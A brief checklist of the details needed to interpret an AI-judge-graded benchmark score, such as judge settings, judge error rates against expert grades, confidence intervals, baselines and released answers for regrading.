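A reader needs the following information to interpret a judge-based score:

- the scoring rule, and the raw score before any correction
- the judge's exact version, prompt and settings, and how many times it graded each answer
- how often the judge passed right answers and failed wrong ones, with the number of expert grades behind each rate, for every agent compared
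- the corrected score and the method used to calculate it
- the number of questions, the number of papers they came from and the number of runs per question
- a confidence interval, and whether it covers variation between questions, runs, judge calls and expert grades
- for any claim that one agent is better, the average difference on the same questions, with its own interval
- the closed-book baseline, and the score the judge gives to the reference answers themselves
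- where to find the agents' answers and the judge's labels, so that others can grade them again
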